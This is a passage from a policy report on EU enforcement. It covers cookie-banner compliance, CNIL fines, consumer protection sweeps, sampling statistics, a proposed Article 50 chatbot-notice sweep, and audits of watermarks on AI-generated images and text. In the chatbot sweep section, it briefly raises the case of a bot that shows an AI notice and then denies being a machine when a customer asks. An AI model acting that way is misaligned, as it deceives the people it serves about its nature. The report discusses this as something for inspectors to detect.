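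Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%, so more than two-thirds still failed this lenient test six years after the law took effect. When the software reported a missing reject option, it was right 91.5% of the time, but it found only 65.2% of the banners that lacked one. The archived copies also showed only about half of the banners that a manual check found. The study is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the exact level. The software would still suit an inspector, who could check the sites it flagged and discard about one in twelve.

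#### Why compliance improved

In May 2021 noyb wrote to the owners of 500 websites that used banner software from OneTrust, one of the largest suppliers, before filing formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% had fixed their banners by August, although no authority had decided a case. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from a third in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

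In France, the CNIL began fining companies over cookies in 2020, with €100 million for Google and €35 million for Amazon (Kaye, in *French watchdog fines Google 100 mln euros for breaching cookies rules*). In December 2021 it sanctioned Google and Meta because refusing cookies was harder than accepting them. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta also made similar changes outside France. By March 2022, 16% more of the French websites in the sample complied, and a further 22% did by September. Compliance had not jumped like this after the CNIL published its recommendation in January 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021.

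The comparison between countries is less clear:

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | None recorded | 2020 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
| Poland | 20.3% | 2 | €40,000 | None recorded |
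| Lithuania | 14.1% | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that compliance correlated moderately with the number of cases (r = 0.42) and more strongly with whether the authority had published guidelines (r = 0.62). This does not show that guidelines work better than fines, because authorities that publish them may be in countries where companies already take privacy seriously, and the French websites did not react to guidelines until a fine followed. Denmark ranked first for compliance with no recorded fines, though its figure is based on only 66 websites. Slovakia did well even though its authority took no action, probably because companies there copied changes made elsewhere.

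Most plausibly, guidelines tell companies what to do and a credible threat makes them do it. The threat came from a campaign group as well as from regulators. The cause of a second surge in 2024 is unclear, although the researchers suggest new EDPB guidelines as a possible cause. One of the researchers works for the CNIL, and the study presents its enforcement favourably, but the timing of the French increase is hard to explain without the Google and Meta cases.

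The suppliers of banner software did little to make banners comply. In 2024 the share of banners with a reject option ranged among suppliers from 13% for Cookies Consent to 55% for Cookiebot, and was 27% on websites that built their own. Three suppliers had 62% of the market, so a few changes to their products could have corrected a large part of the web, but regulators mostly pursued website owners.

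#### How long one banner can take

*Vanity Fair*'s French website shows what happens when a company does not simply give in. CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) sets out the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | noyb complains about the site's cookies |
| September 2021 | The CNIL orders the publisher to comply |
| July 2022 | The CNIL closes the case |
| July and November 2023 | New online checks |
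| February 2025 | Another online check |
| November 2025 | The CNIL fines the publisher €750,000 |

Nearly six years passed between the complaint and the fine, even though an inspector could check the case from a desk. By the end the site had a "refuse all" button, but clicking it still set new tracking cookies, so a scan that looked only for the button would have passed the site.

Three years for a decision on an illegal banner is not unusual in Austria, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*. In August 2022 noyb filed 225 more complaints about OneTrust websites, including that of the French retailer Fnac Darty, and the CNIL told noyb in June 2025 that it was investigating (noyb's *C037-13367 FNAC DARTY*). A separate complaint about the retailer's mobile app led to an inspection in March 2024 and a €7 million fine in October 2026, according to the CNIL's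 *Cookies et application mobile*.

The CNIL has become faster at small cases. A simplified procedure introduced in 2022 lets its chair or a single member of its sanctions committee decide alone, and 67 of its 83 sanctions in 2025 used this procedure. That year it sanctioned 21 organisations for breaking the rules on trackers and sent compliance orders to others. When it fined Google €325 million in September 2025, it also gave the company six months to change how it obtained consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, according to Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025). It closed that order in September 2026, presumably because Google had complied.

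### How far the comparison with Article 50 holds

AI regulators face the same shortage of staff as data protection authorities. If Germany's Federal Network Agency received as many complaints about AI as the CNIL receives about data, the 9,216 hours a year that the German government has budgeted for complaints would allow 27 minutes for each. The agency will probably receive far fewer at first, but people can now produce a long complaint with a chatbot in a few minutes. If complaints needed more time than budgeted, the agency would most obviously take it from market surveillance.

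The AI Act gives authorities more freedom to choose their cases, because a complaint under Article 85 carries no right to a decision. FRA's interviewees wanted help with their lack of such freedom, but the change reduces the leverage of groups such as noyb. People increasingly take data protection authorities to court for responding too slowly, and it is doubtful whether someone who complains about an unlabelled deepfake could do the same. Some interviewees also wanted powers to investigate under cover and better means of identifying who runs a digital service. Market surveillance authorities can already work under cover, but they are no better placed to identify anonymous operators.

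Marcelin notes that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, has no one-stop shop for national cases, so an authority does not have to wait for the regulator in the provider's home country.

Cookie enforcement is also the better precedent here, because the ePrivacy rules fall outside the GDPR's one-stop shop. The CNIL could therefore fine Shein's Irish subsidiary €150 million without waiting for the Irish regulator. National Article 50 cases should resemble the Shein case more than the TikTok inquiry, and the 2025 procedural regulation does not affect them.

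However, independent authorities can give conflicting instructions. The Italian authority's cookie guidance discourages making the option to refuse as prominent as the option to accept, while other authorities require it. Website owners with visitors in Italy and in those other countries therefore get contradictory instructions. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 50 should prevent some of these conflicts, but two national authorities could still disagree over whether a notice reading "digital assistant" is clear enough.

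For the largest providers, the AI Office has the same role as the DPC under the GDPR. No government can slow a case against OpenAI by underfunding its own regulator, and the Commission does not need to negotiate a draft decision with 26 other authorities. But one body still handles all of these cases. The EDPB could overrule the DPC when it was too lenient, whereas no comparable board can order the AI Office to act if it declines a national authority's request.

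Article 50 also places some duties where they should be easier to enforce. The provider of a chatbot owes the notice, so one order against a company that supplies helpdesk bots to thousands of shops could correct all of them. Regulators never achieved this with the suppliers of cookie banners. The cookie precedent is a weaker guide to enforcement against unlabelled deepfakes, because a banner sits at a known address and appears to every visitor.

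Chatbot notices are the closest match. Software could open the chat window on thousands of websites, record the first message and list those that do not mention AI. Inspectors would then establish which of the listed chats are staffed by humans. Data protection authorities already share a free program for similar work, the EDPB's website auditing tool, which records what a site does when an inspector visits it. The third version came out in September 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply. Market surveillance authorities do not appear to have an equivalent for Article 50. If they build one, it should check more than the opening screen, since a bot can display a notice there and still deny being a machine when a customer asks.

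## Consumer protection sweeps

Consumer protection authorities in the EU have inspected websites together in "sweeps" since 2007, when they checked sellers of air tickets. In a sweep, authorities from most member states use the same questionnaire to check a few hundred traders within the same few weeks, then pursue those they suspect of violations under national law. An authority with few staff and thousands of chatbots to supervise could copy the method, so it matters how many violations sweeps have found and how many they have ended.

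### From theme to correction

The legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017), known as the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation. It connects the national authorities in a network, through which they can ask each other for information or enforcement. They may also decide to hold sweeps, which the Commission normally coordinates, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024) and the European Commission's *Sweeps* web page describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

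1. Each year the Commission invites the authorities to choose a theme and judge whether a sweep on it is feasible. They usually hold one large sweep a year, and a smaller group of internet investigators sometimes adds a narrower one.
2. The Commission helps them draft a common questionnaire, so that inspectors in different countries record the same things.
3. Each authority goes through the questions for its own set of traders. Participation is voluntary, but almost all authorities join the large sweeps.
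4. Inspectors flag traders that appear to break the law, and the Commission helps to compile the answers.
5. National authorities investigate flagged traders more closely and decide whether there is a case.
6. They ask the traders to correct the breach, and can open formal proceedings.
7. The Commission publishes totals for the whole sweep, without naming the traders.

Authorities often publish sweep results before traders have corrected the problems found. Inspectors checked Black Friday discounts in November and December 2025, and the European Commission (2026) published the results on 26 March 2026, before national authorities had decided which traders to act against. The published percentages therefore refer to suspected rather than confirmed breaches.

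### Five sweeps and their outcomes

| Sweep | Checked | Flagged | Follow-up figures published with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative shop design, 2022 | 399 online shops | 37% | None |
| Influencers, 2023 | 576 influencers | 62% | None |
| Second-hand goods, 2024 | 356 traders | 52% | None |
| Discounts, 2025 | 314 traders | At least 30%, with another 30% unclear | None |
| Product safety information, 2026 | Nearly 1,700 listings | 42% | 560 orders to marketplaces |

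The theme for 2022 came from a Commission study that April, which had found manipulative designs on 95% of the major platforms it checked. Seven months later, authorities from 25 countries looked for three such designs in online shops. They found fake countdown timers on 42 websites, layouts that steered customers towards a particular choice on 54, and hidden information on 70. An inspector can prove most of this from a desk, for example by letting a timer run out and checking whether the offer is still available. The Commission's results do not show how many of the 148 shops using these designs changed them. In November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban such tactics explicitly.

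Discounts are harder to judge because the web page does not show the product's price history. A shop that advertises a price cut must use the lowest price of the previous 30 days as its reference. The Commission therefore built a tool that records the prices of selected products daily and keeps the evidence. In one 2022 case, a shop offered a product at €23.99 and advertised 40% off an earlier price of €39.99. The tool had recorded a price of €27.99 within the previous 30 days, so the real discount was 14%.

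With this tool, 13 authorities found breaches on 43% of 176 websites in 2022. A year later, a check of more than 500 shops found at least one unlawful discount in over 70% of them, and the 2025 figure was at least 30%. These figures do not form a trend because the shops, the countries and the way of counting all changed. Even within one sweep, the result depends on whether prices or traders are counted. Malta checked eight traders in 2025 and found 30 unlawful offers among 225 prices, or 13%, according to The Business Picture's *EU-wide sweep reveals widespread issues in online discount practices* (2026). The share of traders with at least one unlawful offer would normally be higher.

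Some authorities do take discount cases to court. Ireland's consumer authority has successfully prosecuted several retailers under the same pricing rules, including Boots and Brown Thomas Arnotts (CCPC, 2026). Ireland also took part in the 2025 sweep, but these prosecutions did not result from it.

The 2026 exercise is the closest to Article 50 in that market surveillance authorities ran it. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that they checked listings for childcare and gym products on 35 online marketplaces. Only 58% of the listings named the manufacturer, identified the product and gave a responsible person in the EU, as product safety law requires. No laboratory tested the goods, so a product with a compliant listing could still have been dangerous.

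The authorities sent 560 orders to the marketplaces. None of the other four sweeps has a published enforcement figure. In a year, the share of marketplaces registered in the EU's product safety portal rose from 53% to 91%, and the share with a contact point for consumers rose from 64% to 100%, although the authorities may not have checked the same marketplaces both times. A few dozen large companies evidently corrected a registration gap much faster than their many sellers learned to fill in a listing. The orders went to the marketplaces, whereas Article 50 places no duty on a platform that only hosts a deepfake.

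Investigating one large trader properly takes far longer than a sweep. In November 2024 the CPC network notified the online marketplace Temu of practices including fake discounts, fake reviews and pressure selling. On 26 November 2026 it accepted Temu's promises to change them, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). Three national authorities led the case, which did not come from a sweep. It ended without a fine, but Temu had changed many of the practices by then, and national authorities can fine it if it breaks its promises.

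The Commission can currently only coordinate such cases. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the Commission's November 2026 proposals would let it investigate the largest ones itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposals would also require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative in the EU. They concern consumer law and would not directly strengthen Article 50, but an AI-generated celebrity endorsement will often break both.

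### Influencers as a precedent for deepfake labels

An influencer who takes money to praise a face cream must tell followers that the post is advertising. Of all the duties in consumer law, this one most closely resembles the duty to label deepfakes. It applies to a very large number of small publishers and takes one or two words to fulfil. Viewers cannot see a breach, because they cannot tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one without knowing about the payment, just as a viewer of a good deepfake cannot tell that the event never happened.

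In November 2023 authorities from 24 countries examined the posts of 576 influencers. They found that 97% published commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it. More than a third did not use platforms' disclosure labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" notice. Many used vaguer terms like "collaboration" or simply thanked the brand. The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation.

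Inspectors had to recognise a post as commercial before they could count it as undisclosed. This is easy when influencers promote their own brands, as 40% did, or thank a company by name. A paid post that looks like ordinary enthusiasm would not appear in the figures, so the real level of non-disclosure may well have been higher. The problem would be worse in a deepfake sweep, because inspectors would mostly catch fakes that were badly made or already famous.

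#### Did disclosure rise afterwards?

The effect of the EU influencer sweep on disclosure is unknown because the authorities have not repeated it. The best before-and-after measurement comes from the United Kingdom, which did not take part in the sweep. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's self-regulator, checked a group of Instagram accounts for a 2021 report and rechecked 122 of them in 2024. The share of their ads with adequate disclosure had risen from 35% to 49%, according to Lewis Silkin (2025), and the ASA attributed the rise partly to its own monitoring and enforcement.

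It is hard to confirm that the ASA deserves that credit. It had no comparison group of accounts it had left alone, and awareness of the rules probably grew everywhere in those three years. The accounts it measured also had a record of actual or suspected non-disclosure, and people picked for unusually bad behaviour tend to look somewhat better when measured again. Even with these effects in the ASA's favour, half of the ads still broke the rules.

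The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* reports that 57% of influencer ads complied across all the accounts it monitored in 2024. The EU sweep's figure of one in five could describe much the same behaviour, because the ASA counted ads and the EU authorities counted influencers who always disclosed. If every influencer disclosed 57% of their ads at random, and an inspector looked at three ads from each, only about 19% of influencers would have disclosed all three.

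French figures differ more sharply. The advertising industry's self-regulator, ARPP (2026), reviewed 9,810 confirmed commercial collaborations and found that compliance rose from 32% in 2020 to 90% in the first half of 2025. The state's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, found breaches by six in ten of about 60 influencers it had targeted since 2021 (*Marketing d'influence*, 2023). In 2024 it checked nearly 260, and more than half still had irregularities, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale.

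Both could be accurate. The DGCCRF chose influencers it had reason to suspect and also checked other consumer rules, while the ARPP looked at disclosure in known collaborations, which probably involve established brands and agencies. Professional advertisers in France seem to have learned to label their ads, while the rest remain a problem. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The ARPP has certified 2,319 influencers through a training scheme, and TikTok promised EU authorities in 2022 to review posts by users with more than 10,000 followers for undisclosed advertising. Either could matter as much as inspections.

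Complaints do not fill the gap, because viewers do not report an ad that they mistook for a recommendation. In research commissioned in 2025, many people were confident that they could spot influencer advertising but often could not, according to the ASA's *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing summary report*.

#### The brand as a witness

When an influencer advertises a product, the brand that paid for the post usually has an invoice or contract. An authority that suspects an undisclosed advertisement can therefore ask the brand, which normally has a registered address and more to lose than the influencer. Article 11 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would build on this by requiring brands to ensure that the influencers they pay comply. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), influencers would have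 to disclose every commercial post with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" and, on online platforms, use the platform's own declaration tool. Standard wording and placement would make these disclosures easy for software to check.

Someone who makes a deepfake alone has no paying partner. The nearest equivalent is the company whose generator made the file. That company may have logs and should have marked the file, but this helps only if investigators can identify the generator. A fake endorsement in a paid advertisement, by contrast, involves an advertiser with an invoice. Deepfake enforcement could plausibly start with such advertisements, using the methods that consumer authorities already use on influencers.

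### What a sample of 400 can establish

Suppose that 20,000 companies in a country run a chatbot on their website, and that an authority draws 400 of them at random. It finds that 120, or 30%, give no adequate notice. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{400}} \approx 0.045,$$

so the true share is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. The margin is widest when half the companies break the rule, at 4.9 points, hence the rule of thumb that 400 traders give an estimate to within about five points. The number of companies in the country hardly matters, and 400 would do almost as well for 200,000. Halving the margin, on the other hand, takes four times as many inspections.

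This is a cost-effective way to measure compliance, but it achieves very little as enforcement. At a violation rate of 30%, some 6,000 companies break the rule, and the inspectors have found 120 of them. If they correct every one, the national rate falls from 30% to 29.4%. A violator's chance of inspection is 2% in any one sweep and about 18% over ten annual sweeps with a fresh sample each time. Those odds would change a company's behaviour only if it feared publicity or a heavy fine.

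The calculation also assumes a random sample. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 companies are large, with a violation rate of 12%, and the other 18,000 are small, with a rate of 32%, which gives 30% overall. Inspectors who choose companies they have heard of might end up with 300 large ones and 100 small ones. They would expect to find 36 + 32 = 68 violations, a rate of 17% with a calculated margin of under four points, although the true rate is 13 points higher. Inspecting 2,000 companies in the same proportions would shrink the calculated margin but not the error.

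If the authority knows how many large and small companies there are, it can weight the two results and recover the 30%, but it often does not know this.

Targeting suspect products, by contrast, pushes the figure up. Among products the DGCCRF took from online shops for testing, the share that French laboratories judged dangerous rose from 25% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. The authority attributes the rise to its focus on sensitive products such as toys, childcare articles and electrical goods. Inspectors may have become better at choosing what to test, without online shopping becoming any more dangerous.

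The influencer sweep leaned towards large accounts. At least 301 of the 576 influencers had more than 100,000 followers and only 73 had between 5,000 and 100,000, according to European Interest, although small accounts presumably far outnumber large ones. The Commission's results for the consumer sweeps do not mention random sampling, so the percentages apply to the traders checked and not to the market. National results are less reliable still, because the 314 traders in the 2025 discount sweep come to about 13 per country, and even a random sample of 13 has a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points.

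An authority can both measure compliance and identify targets for enforcement if it keeps the random and targeted samples separate. For its 2024 report, the ASA monitored a random selection of accounts, accounts with recent complaints or sanctions, and the group from its earlier report. It treated only the random selection as a broad indication of how often influencers disclose.

### A sketch of an Article 50 sweep

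Company chatbots would be a natural theme for a first sweep under Article 50, since they sit at known web addresses and inspectors can easily see whether the notice is there. No public register of them exists, so the authority would have to build its own list. It could draw company websites at random from the national business register and use software to find those with a chat window, much as researchers have scanned for cookie banners. If one site in ten had a chatbot, it would have to scan about 4,000 sites to find 400.

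For each chatbot, inspectors could answer five questions on a computer and again on a phone:

- Does a notice that the user is dealing with an AI appear by the first message?
- What are its exact words, and where do they appear?
- What answer does a user get who asks whether this is a machine?
- Is the audience likely to include children or elderly people, so that the company could not argue that the AI was obvious?
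- Which company supplied the chatbot?

Some chats will turn out to have human staff, and test conversations will not always show whether a person or a bot is replying. Inspectors should mark the uncertain cases as unclear and write to the company. The staff time estimate below uses assumed durations because no authority has published any for this kind of work.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
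| Questionnaire, sample and training | | 150 |
| Inspection of 400 chatbots | 45 minutes each | 300 |
| Second check of flagged or unclear cases | 160 cases, 30 minutes each | 80 |
| Letters to violators and a check of the correction | 120 companies, 6 hours each | 720 |
| Contested cases | 20 companies, a further 40 hours each | 800 |
| Total | | 2,050 |

The total is about 7% of the 28,480 hours a year that the German government has budgeted for AI market surveillance at the Federal Network Agency. About a quarter of the total goes to finding the violations, and the rest to getting them corrected. An understaffed authority will be tempted to publish the percentage and skip most of the letters.

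The question about suppliers could help authorities correct many more violations. If 40 of the 120 violators rented the same product, which came without a notice, that product probably runs on about 10% of all company chatbots, or 2,000 websites. One order to the supplier, which must provide the notice, could correct the chatbots of about 1,960 companies that no inspector had visited. Consumer authorities have already used this approach. After talks with the CPC network in 2022, Shopify, which supplies ready-made online shops, agreed to change its templates so that its clients' shops would display the contact details that EU law requires.

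No authority appears to have announced an Article 50 sweep by early December 2026. The Commission's list of consumer sweeps up to 2025 contains none on AI chatbots, even though BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked the CPC network to act on ChatGPT in April 2023 and the authorities agreed that generative AI needed closer assessment. Consumer authorities could use their own law to hold a sweep on bots that mislead customers. Market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking compliance with Article 50, and many of them would first need the legal powers to write to companies.

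## Testing image generators for machine-readable marks

Authorities could sweep image generators much as they could chatbots, using pictures that inspectors make themselves. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) of Maastricht University made pictures with 50 widely used generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 (38%). The study appeared before the marking duty applied, so the other 31 were not breaking the law, but an authority could copy most of the method. How much a test can prove depends on the kind of mark.

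### How marks work and who can read them

An image file contains pixels and extra information called metadata, such as the date or the camera model. A generator can note in the metadata that AI made the picture, but anyone can edit a plain note. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium, therefore publishes a standard for signing these notes. The software computes a short code from the picture, then signs the code and the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate, and the check fails if somebody has changed the picture or the note. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU's current expectations for signed metadata.

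One free program can read every company's C2PA marks because the format is public. But the signature does not stop anyone from deleting a mark, and a screenshot omits the mark because it copies only the pixels.

An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is part of the picture itself. Some generators add it to the finished image by changing pixel values or, more robustly, the frequencies that image compression works with. Others build a pattern into the random noise from which the model develops the picture. In each case the detector must be set up to look for that particular pattern. If a company published its pattern, an attacker could alter a picture until the mark disappeared, or add the mark to a genuine photograph. Companies therefore have a reason to run the detector only on their own servers or keep it private. At the time of the Maastricht study, Meta said it used an invisible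 watermark but had not released a detector. One company's detector generally cannot read another's marks, so a negative result from Google's detector means only that it found no Google mark.

A provider can also keep a record of what its system produced. Fingerprinting reduces each picture to a compact description and stores it in a database, much as YouTube does to recognise copyrighted material. Logging stores the output itself, which suits text better. Editing a file's metadata does not affect these records, but outsiders need access to the company's database to use them. A log of everything customers generate is also a privacy risk.

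Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it depends on a statistical watermark. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. In a simple version, a secret key favours half of the candidates at each step. Ordinary text then contains favoured tokens about half the time by chance, and marked text contains more. If the share in marked text is 60%, length makes a large difference:

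| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens in ordinary text | Favoured tokens in marked text | Chance that ordinary text scores as high as marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | About 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

Editing weakens the signal, and *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) adds that no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting. The paper proposes a test that compares a text with samples known to be marked and samples known to be unmarked, then reports "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The user sets separate limits on how often the test attributes an unmarked text to the generator and how often it clears a marked one. This would help an authority that has a single suspicious article. An inspector testing a provider can instead generate several hundred long texts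 and measure how many the detector recognises.

### What the Maastricht audit found

Rijsbosch and colleagues divided the market into four scenarios based on who makes the model and who runs the app. The table shows their results as counts for each scenario.

| Scenario | Example | Systems | Any mark | Mark on only some images | Visible label that users could not remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
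| Company runs its own model | ChatGPT | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App connects to another company's model | Canva | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Model or small app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Stable Diffusion | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| App under its own brand, model not disclosed | Starryai | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers chose the first group by searching Google for AI image generation and keeping companies that offered free access in Europe. The second group came from the top 15 results from Google, and the fourth from the top 15 in Apple's App Store. The Hugging Face group contained the five most downloaded image models with a built-in test window and five trending small apps.

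The researchers asked each system for at least two pictures, a harmless one of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second, they asked for a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead. They checked the files with a metadata reader, the C2PA checker and the two watermark detectors they could obtain, and also read the documentation and any public code. The tool that combines the file checks is public, so an authority could use or build on it.

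The 38% figure overstates how well the companies mark their images, because it includes five generators that marked only some of their images and six that relied on unsigned metadata alone. Only Google's Gemini showed both metadata and a watermark, but its metadata did not follow the C2PA standard, so none of the 50 showed the combination of signed metadata and a watermark that the EU now expects.

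The study gives ChatGPT and an obscure Hugging Face app the same weight, so marking across the market as a whole may have been better than its results suggest. The companies that run their own models are the best at marking and mostly fall under the AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the apps in the second and fourth groups, where only 9 of 30 had any mark.

The 8% figure for deepfake labels is a weaker guide to compliance. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated the companies behind the generators as deployers and looked for a visible label in the picture itself. But whoever publishes the deepfake has the duty to label it, so a company that leaves visible labelling to its professional customers does not necessarily break the law.

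Two pictures per generator are also too little evidence to support a fine. If a generator marks half of its pictures at random, both test pictures will carry a mark a quarter of the time. An inspector who wants to be 95% confident that a generator marks at least 95% of its output needs 59 pictures, all of them marked, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Testing 50 generators this way takes about 3,000 pictures. Software can check them quickly, but free accounts often limit how many pictures a user can make.

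Rijsbosch and colleagues could not rule out that some companies used undisclosed watermarks. Having an undisclosed watermark is no longer a defence, because providers must now make their marks detectable.

### Tests since August 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full audit since the duty began, but Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested the detectors that providers must now offer. Its 243 tests covered general chatbots, video companies such as HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven providers had no dedicated public detector. Of the others, only one had a detector that recognised every picture its own generator had made.

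Indicator considered the missing detectors an apparent breach, but the AI Act gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. The failed detections are at least as worrying. The generator may have left some pictures unmarked, or the detector may have missed the marks. An outsider often cannot tell which, but Article 50(2) makes the provider responsible for both. The transition period has now ended, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out, so the same results would now be evidence of a violation. Nobody seems to have published such a test in the first days of December.

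Marking of text lags behind marking of images. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Google had a text watermark in use by 2024, and Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark the text that Claude writes. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI had built a text watermark but was still withholding it in September. It also objects that the AI Act does not require a shared test protocol, an independent audit or a detector outside the vendor's control. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on companies' claims, while an authority can at least demand their test results.

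*Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an audit of a commercial system that wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day. The company acknowledged in its documentation that the system was generative, but the texts had no machine-readable mark. An automated audit found the same four problems as a manual audit by experts. On a separate chatbot, the automated audit took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the experts. Authorities could also save time this way if companies gave them comparable access.

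### What the Code of Practice requires

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that translates Article 50 into technical measures. The Commission and the AI Board found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith (2026). The provider section of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to do the following:

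- Apply two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, to images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF. Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs only the watermark. Fingerprints and logs are optional extras.
- Offer a free detector for every kind of mark they use. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if running the detector is expensive, but authorities, journalists and researchers always have free and unlimited access.
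- Test the marks before launch and regularly afterwards, including against common changes such as cropping and against deliberate attacks.
- Make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027.

According to IPTC, fact-checkers still have to upload a picture to each provider's detector in turn. The Code gives providers several ways to end this. They can adopt a common interface that sends a query to the right detector, add a public signpost to the file that names the detector to use, run a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. The signpost need not reveal the watermark's secret pattern, so it doesn't make the watermark easier to remove. But companies can choose different options, so inspectors may still need several tools in February.

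Several smaller provisions would help an authority prove a case. Users can download a detection result with a digital signature, a timestamp and a code that identifies the tested file, which makes the result harder for the company to dispute later. A company that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities. Signatories must also provide their compliance documentation and access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request. National authorities have no clear right to source code in Article 50 cases, so this commitment could save them a legal dispute.

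For attribution, the Code only encourages providers to record the names of the company and the AI system in the metadata. The certificate behind the signature will often identify the provider anyway, but an inspector who finds a watermark without metadata has to find out whose watermark it is.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section and 219 had signed the deployer section, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories to the provider section include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a leading developer of open image models. They also include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the generator market the section covers.

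The list does not include Adobe, Midjourney, xAI, Stability AI, Runway, Ideogram, Canva, ElevenLabs, ByteDance, Alibaba, Amazon or Apple. Of the ten companies in the Maastricht study that ran their own models, only OpenAI and Google have signed. Six of the other eight already marked their images at the time, including Adobe, which also uses C2PA. The lack of a signature is therefore poor evidence that a company does not mark its images.

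Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) says that signing the Code of Practice makes it easier for companies to demonstrate compliance but creates no presumption of conformity, and authorities can still find a violation. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may have to compare their measures with the Code's and may receive more requests for information.

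This treatment makes sense for paperwork but would be a poor way to choose whom to inspect. If authorities concentrated on non-signatories, a company could sign, ship a weak watermark and expect fewer questions. The test pictures cost the same for signatories and non-signatories, so an authority could start by giving every company the same test and consider the signature only when a company fails. It could then hold a signatory to its own documentation and ask a non-signatory to explain its method from the beginning. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) likewise treats proof under the AI Act as mainly a documentation duty, with the provider having to show at an audit that its marks work.

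Authorities in different countries may also reach different decisions about the same non-signatory. The European Commission expects each market surveillance authority to assess alternative measures individually, so one could accept a single strong watermark that another rejects. The Code also allows signatories to use a single technique, but only if they can prove it performs at least as well as two layers.

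### Open models, resellers and foreign apps

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. The Maastricht researchers tested five such models through Hugging Face's test windows and found no mark in any of the pictures. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the developers of the most popular open models, include a watermarking program with some of these models. But the program runs after the model has finished the picture, and whoever builds an app from the model can leave it out.

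A mark that the model adds while generating the picture would be harder to leave out, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect that bad actors would need significant extra effort to remove it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, asked the Code's drafters to strengthen the requirements for open-weight models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final Code softened the rules on marking at model level and only encourages developers to add such marks.

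An image generator that runs on a home computer needs a secret key to sign a picture's metadata, and anyone who has the program can extract the key and sign whatever they like. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys for systems that run locally, which makes their signatures less trustworthy.

A developer that publishes only a model may sign the Code voluntarily, as Black Forest Labs has, but the marking duty falls on whoever turns the model into an app, often a small company that knows little about watermarking. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes how this can fail when three suppliers in a chain each assume that another has added the mark. Segmind, which resells access to other developers' models, admitted after the duty had begun that its provenance marking was "in progress, not shipped" (Segmind).

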